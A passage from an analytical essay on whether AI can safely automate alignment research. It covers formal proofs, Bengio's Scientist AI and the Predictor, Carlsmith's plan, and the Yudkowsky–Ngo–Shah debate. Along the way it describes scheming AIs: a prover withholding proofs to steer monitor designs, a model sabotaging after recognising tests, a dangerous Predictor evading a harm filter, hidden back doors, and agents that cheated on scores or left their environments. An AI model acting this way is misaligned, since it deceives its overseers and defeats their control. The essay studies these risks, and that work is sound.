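Developers could also train an AI on tasks that people can judge and hope it learns to do the harder ones. For example, to get an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, Bowkis and colleagues suggest training it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. These results are known, and an AI that predicts them well might understand what makes a model honest.

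An AI trained to predict test scores might equally have learned the tests' flaws. An accurate predictor of MASK scores, for example, would give a perfect score to a model that tells the same lie every time. To find out which has happened, researchers would need to judge the experiments the AI designs, but they trained it on the easier task of prediction because they couldn't judge those experiments reliably. People therefore have to judge whether predicting scores is closely enough related to designing experiments, unless somebody develops a theory that predicts how training generalises.

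Some people expect training on a widening range of checkable tasks to improve performance on everything else. An AI trained only on mathematics would depend heavily on this generalisation to weigh evidence. Today's models write well, which looks like an example of it, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers could train models on it directly. The agents in the shadow evaluations were good at engineering but bad at deciding when an idea had failed, which also suggests that training checkable skills doesn't automatically produce good judgement.

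Researchers can test both remedies on questions with known answers. They could give non-experts a question that experts can settle and see whether AI helps them reach the experts' answer. They could also use research completed after the model's training cutoff, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. Success would be encouraging, but people would still have to judge whether it carried over to questions that no expert can settle.

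Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and developers would reward the first AI when those predictions were accurate. Reviewers would have much less to read, and the reward would be easy to calculate. However, if the original studies shared a false assumption, the most faithful summary would probably contain it too.

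### Judging research at expert level

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he sets a lower target. If AI only has to match the best human experts, people don't have to judge superhuman work straight away. They already judge expert research whenever they review a colleague's paper. And if humans could eventually solve alignment by themselves, they must be able to recognise good alignment research, or they would never know they had succeeded.

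Carlsmith sees a gap in this argument. People reading a colleague's paper usually also have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. With an AI, they have to get such evidence by studying how it behaves elsewhere and what happens inside it. This matters more as the work becomes harder to judge.

Expert level is also a vague standard, since experts disagree about which alignment research is good. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed on pairs of proposals only slightly more often than chance before discussing them. Finished papers are also hard to judge. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

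Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a case for safety is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of that work themselves to get to expert-level AI researchers. He also expects companies to work hard on judging fuzzy tasks, because they will want AI to do biology and business strategy as well.

Leike agrees about the target. He concedes in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning superintelligence could be extremely difficult, though the subtitle adds that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. He expects them to be able to understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

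He also suggests that developers could make up for models' poor research taste by training them on examples of good taste, letting them try many ideas and keeping the interesting results, or asking them to replicate important findings many times. These methods should help when models have too many bad ideas or get lucky results. Replication helps much less with a mistake that the models share, because they can repeat it each time, which is also why a thousand studies were hardly better than ten.

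Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the AI Security Institute's paper with Bowkis, made this objection in a reply to Leike. He argued that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that research by one model, or a few similar ones, would lose this protection. He added that the work involves small judgements throughout, too many for anyone to check them all. He also thought errors would become more common as models moved beyond what people have written about and relied more on human preferences.

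Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and tell the models to avoid them. He thought that most of the small judgements didn't matter much, and that models wouldn't need to go far beyond human ability, since developers could collect data from alignment researchers. But he also said that getting models to do better work on fuzzy tasks was one of the plan's biggest weak points.

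His answer about correlated errors works for errors that people can recognise, but not for those they share with the models, which training on human judgement tends to produce. The risk from small judgements can also add up. If a project contains 40 of them and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that matters, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is. That risk is tolerable if other groups make different mistakes, but much less so if every group uses the same model.

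Pfau also doubted that AI research would stay readable. A model that does many papers' worth of work in a week may, like experienced scientists, develop a sense of what is worth trying that it can't explain. Developers would then have to either act on its judgment without understanding its reasons or accept slower research. Leike's claim that people can read an expert-level researcher's work is reasonable for a single paper, but it is less clear whether they could follow a whole research programme at that speed.

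### Choosing the statement

Restricting an AI to formal proofs would avoid several of these problems, because a sound proof checker's result doesn't depend on how convincing a proof looks, and the checker can process far more proofs than people could read.

People would still have to judge the statements. If an AI proposes them and people choose the ones they like, training for approval will favour definitions that look right, much as it favours research that looks right. If people write the statements themselves, they avoid this problem but can still leave something out.

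Formal proofs can also share a mistake. Suppose that ten proofs replace the ten studies, and that all of them use the same definition of scheming. There is a 20 per cent chance that the definition is wrong in a way that lets the proofs succeed whether or not the model is scheming. If the definition is right, the proofs rule out scheming completely. The probability of scheming is then 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.67 per cent, which is almost the same as the 16.72 per cent from the fallible studies.

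When output is formal, people have to judge whether the right statement was chosen, but they can have much less to judge overall, as readers of Duclaux and colleagues' proofs did. Many people can examine a short definition, and they can spend months on it if it matters enough. This helps with a claim such as "this program never deletes a file without permission", but nobody yet has a formal definition of "this model is not scheming" that experts would accept.

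## Arrangements that confine only part of the work

A confined AI could do some steps of alignment research while people or other systems do the rest, but information would have to pass between them. Whatever the AI receives adds to its knowledge, and its output can change what people do next.

The table compares four such arrangements. One is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system for explaining and predicting.

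| Arrangement | What the AI sees | What it returns | Who acts on it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write statements, the AI proves them | A formal statement and its axioms | A proof, or nothing | A proof checker, then anyone who relies on the theorem | Everything that nobody has formalised |
| The AI proposes experiments, people run them | Data and reports of earlier experiments | The next experiment | The people who run it | Speed, because every round waits for people |
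| Scientist AI | Data about the world, including human writing | Probabilities and explanations | The people who asked | Work that requires acting |
| Carlsmith's order of work | Whatever general models see | Experiments and proofs first, conceptual work later | Developers | Early AI help with conceptual research |

### People write the statements

If people take two weeks to state a problem and six months to prove the theorem, a fast AI prover shortens the project to about two weeks. A statement in set theory gives the prover little information about the world, but one that includes the code of a real monitoring program gives it more.

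A prover can influence what a team builds by withholding proofs, which is easy to overlook because the checker rejects every false proof. Suppose a team has two designs for a monitor and asks for a proof that each one works. The prover returns a proof for design A and nothing for design B, so the team builds A. B's proof may have been too hard to find, but a misaligned prover could also have found it and withheld it. Over 20 such choices, a prover could steer the team to any of about a million combinations of designs.

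Choosing which designs succeed would give the prover much less power than lying would, because every design in the combination would still have a valid proof. The team could also give the unproved statements to a second prover with different training. But if the formal statements leave out something important, a prover could still favour designs that are flawed in that respect.

### People run the experiments

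Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The AI forms several theories that fit the data and proposes an experiment to tell them apart. People run the experiment and add the result to the data, and the cycle repeats.

A good experiment should greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose a chatbot abandons correct answers when users object. It may have learned that agreement earns approval, or it may treat each objection as evidence that it was wrong. Assume the two theories are equally likely before the experiment.

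One experiment tells the chatbot that a program generates the objections at random. If it keeps giving in with probability 0.9 under the approval theory and 0.1 under the evidence theory, the expected information gain is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

Making the objections more polite might instead give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a gain of 0.03 bits, so the first experiment is about 18 times as informative. If the chatbot keeps giving in during the first experiment, the probability of the approval theory rises from 50 to 90 per cent.

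To find such experiments, Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate the information gain and another to propose experiments that score well. The system would simulate the training data by picking a candidate experiment, supposing that one of its theories is true, and predicting the result. People would only have to run the experiments it finally proposes.

The AI then learns something about the world from each report. The result above shows what kind of answer people reward. The AI might next ask for 200 volunteers to argue with the chatbot, and for a record of which replies changed their minds. After a few rounds, an AI that started with only statistics could have a useful model of human persuasion, built from data it requested. It also learns from refusals and delays what its users can do and what worries them.

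The AI's proposals give it influence over how people spend their time and which data they collect. Bengio and colleagues warn that the AI might tamper with its sources of information. They suggest ruling this out when defining the experiment, and screening proposals for danger and ethical problems.

They also explain how someone could turn their system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. A research cycle works similarly, with people carrying the information between queries. Resetting the AI between queries doesn't break the loop if the dataset still contains the earlier results. People can break it by refusing to run an experiment, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

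These arrangements also slow the work down. Anthropic's agents tried roughly 150 methods against each alignment failure within 48 hours. If a person needed a working day to set up, run and report each one, the same search would take 30 working weeks. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the alternative, in which AI systems connected to automated laboratories design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. This removes the delay, but it also removes the person who could have refused to run an experiment.

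### Scientist AI

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Given data D, the weight of a theory T depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, it gets 1,024 times less weight. To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the inference machine approximates an average over all the theories:

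P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose a model has passed every honesty test, and two theories explain this equally well. The first is that the model is honest and has a 1 per cent chance of sabotaging its work after release, and the second is that it recognises tests and has a 41 per cent chance of doing so. Asked how likely sabotage is, Scientist AI should answer 21 per cent, the average of the two. A system that had settled on the first theory would answer 1 per cent, although the data favour neither.

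Unlike a mathematics-only prover, Scientist AI would contain a great deal of knowledge about people. The design limits the system's output and avoids giving it goals. The system would return probabilities, keep no memory between questions, and receive no reward for the effects of its answers. It would also treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate whether the sentence is true.

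This distinction addresses the problem of the reporter that says whatever a person would conclude from a vault's cameras. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that we could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, though it might not reveal everything it knows. He doesn't claim a complete solution.

For safety research, Bengio and colleagues would use the system to help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. It could look for weaknesses in proposed methods and suggest experiments to decide between theories. They consider this safer than asking an untrusted agent, which might supply code with a hidden back door. But the advantage depends on the system really having no goals of its own.

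Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90 per cent chance of collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. If it gives a 5 per cent chance, the bank may survive. Both predictions could be accurate once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. An online critic objected that this makes the predictions less accurate, because people want predictions so they can act on them.

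### What has happened since 2025

In the short-term version of the 2025 plan, developers would adapt an existing language model to estimate the risk of another AI's actions, while in the full version they would train a new system from scratch. At that time, researchers had tried the proposed methods for generating theories only in specific domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks.

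Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops the idea. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the central component, the Predictor, as a system that is not trained to act in the world. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument for the Predictor's safety, which its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI".

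*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) combines a Predictor with an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements that may help answer a question. For example, the Explainer might sketch a proof, and the Predictor would then judge how likely each step is to be true. The paper states what the data preparation must achieve, including separating claims from facts, but does not give a complete algorithm for it.

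Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous when a filter blocks answers the Predictor expects to cause harm. To get past this filter, a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such Predictors are rare and that training doesn't reward them, because it never uses the consequences of an answer as feedback.

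An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose it takes 40 wrong answers, all in the harmful direction, to cause a catastrophe, and each answer independently has a one-in-two chance of being wrong in that way. The chance of getting all 40 is about one in a trillion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw in training makes all 40 answers wrong in that way, the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 per cent. Ruling out such a flaw requires evidence about real training runs.

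The safety result also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available evidence, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal. LawZero lists other work too, including a study of whether a network might recognise, from the kind of random noise that developers add, that it is being trained. The study is relevant to safety generally, but it doesn't test a working Scientist AI.

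*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, says that Bengio and colleagues have not thought through the problems that success would bring. They do discuss one of these problems in the 2025 paper. A user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do next and carrying out the answers. They propose that a second copy of the system screen questions and answers, but say that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse.

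### Checkable research first

Carlsmith would use general AI systems and begin with the tasks that people can check best. Developers would first automate research they can test with experiments and formal methods, then use the automated labour to improve the tools for judging conceptual research.

Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether debates between AIs help people reach correct answers. They could also improve tools for looking inside models, or study how behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check. Carlsmith admits that oversight is harder to test in subjects like philosophy and forecasting, where the truth is hard to establish. Researchers may have to test a method on physics questions and hope it works elsewhere.

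The order makes sense only if people can do most of the conceptual work that the early stages require. If thirty researchers can divide the work among themselves, they could finish 30 person-years of it in about a year, but 3,000 person-years would take them a century. In that case they would want AI help, but an AI they could trust with conceptual research is what the plan is meant to produce. Carlsmith recognises this circularity.

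He expects superintelligence to require a great deal of conceptual work but is cautiously optimistic that an expert-level alignment researcher will need no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. This is plausible for designing training methods but more doubtful for deciding whether the resulting system is safe.

Alignment research involves dangerous subjects such as human psychology, and Carlsmith grants that this is a reason to automate narrower sciences instead. But he thinks the extra risk is worth taking, since general models already know these subjects. If a model might be scheming, he would prefer another plan. Without one, he would use the model only temporarily, and mainly for work that people can check thoroughly.

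### Yudkowsky's objection

In discussions with other researchers in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that does better alignment research than people is dangerous because of the work it can do, so a narrow method would not make it safe. He compared asking for a safe one to asking for "nonwet water".

He reasoned that every output of an AI has effects in the world, even if the AI's makers call its task purely intellectual. He also reasoned that some problems require a powerful mind to think about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. In alignment, his examples were writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He thought it would be less dangerous to have a superintelligence design microscopic machines than to have it work on alignment.

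Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could separate useful abilities from dangerous ones as easily as they hoped. A system trained to drive red cars can drive blue cars too, because both tasks need the same skills. He suspected that proving theorems also uses skills that help with manipulating people, and that anyone who doesn't know what these skills are will underestimate the overlap.

He objected to a theorem prover mostly because he thought it would not be useful enough. He imagined that aliens would save the world in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought a system that had memorised a vast number of shallow proof patterns might then be enough, though he wasn't sure. But he saw no significant overlap between finding such a proof and solving alignment.

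The objection applies more strongly when an AI proposes experiments. Yudkowsky considered a plan dangerous if nobody understood it, even if people carried it out. Most researchers could inspect a proposal to retrain a small chatbot on different examples, but they might not understand a proposal for an entirely new kind of AI. Running that experiment themselves would then provide little protection.

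Whether the objection applies to Scientist AI depends on the question it is asked. If the question is "Will this training method produce an honest model?", the system only has to assess somebody else's plan. Answering "Which training method is most likely to produce an honest model?" would be more useful, but the system would have to search through many plans, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that asking the system for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agents, even without a reward.

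Carlsmith can reply that he only wants a researcher at the level of the best human experts. He also argues that each AI can work on limited tasks without having long-term goals. But Yudkowsky also discussed systems barely smarter than people. Building a friendly AI was the only task he could think of for such a system that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and he thought an AI trusted with that task would already have to be aligned.

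### The answers from Ngo and Shah

The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Human brains evolved for survival and competition, and very little for science. An AI that learned mainly by answering questions might therefore become an excellent scientist well before it became good at taking over the world. Ngo cited GPT-3 as evidence, because it could do some reasoning without acting much like an agent.

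Yudkowsky accepted that science might be easier to learn than taking over the world, but he expected people to overestimate how far an AI could advance in science alone. Ngo expected plenty of people to be willing to use even narrow systems in ways that could destroy the world.

Shah expected AI to improve gradually, with its shallow rules of thumb becoming less shallow. Measures that fail against an extremely capable AI might still work long enough to be useful. He suggested that AI could label the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another model behave badly.

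Yudkowsky called these ideas tricks with loss functions, the formulas that training is meant to minimise, and didn't expect them to be enough. He argued that with better tools for looking inside a model, researchers might see that it was planning to kill people but still not know how to stop it. Shah replied that researchers could also train the model on the inputs that made it behave badly, which would change its behaviour.

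Anthropic's auditing agents and its experiments on ten alignment failures show that AI systems now do some of what Shah described. AI can therefore do useful alignment research without being powerful enough to cause the catastrophe Yudkowsky feared.

This doesn't refute him, because he expected that weak systems could help a little. He predicted that an AI's abilities would carry over to new and more dangerous situations but its willingness to accept correction would not. Anthropic's results on small models provide little evidence about that prediction, and the failure of one method on Sonnet 4 is only slight evidence for his view.

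The evidence on whether abilities can be separated is also mixed. The agents in the shadow evaluations were much better at engineering than at judgement, so some research skills can be separated. But the strongest mathematical systems are general models that can also write software and discuss human psychology. Their breadth resembles Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars, though it may only reflect that developers deliberately trained them on all of those subjects. A fairer test would be to train a very capable system on mathematics alone and see what else it could do.

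The development of GPT-3's successors supports part of Ngo's answer, because learning to predict text produced a lot of reasoning ability without much pursuit of goals. But developers then used rewards to train their models for long tasks, because customers want AI that gets things done. Some of the resulting agents cheated on their scores or acted outside the environments their developers intended, which weakens another part of his answer. A powerful predictor without goals may be possible, but a company that built one would have to resist the commercial pressure to turn it into an agent.
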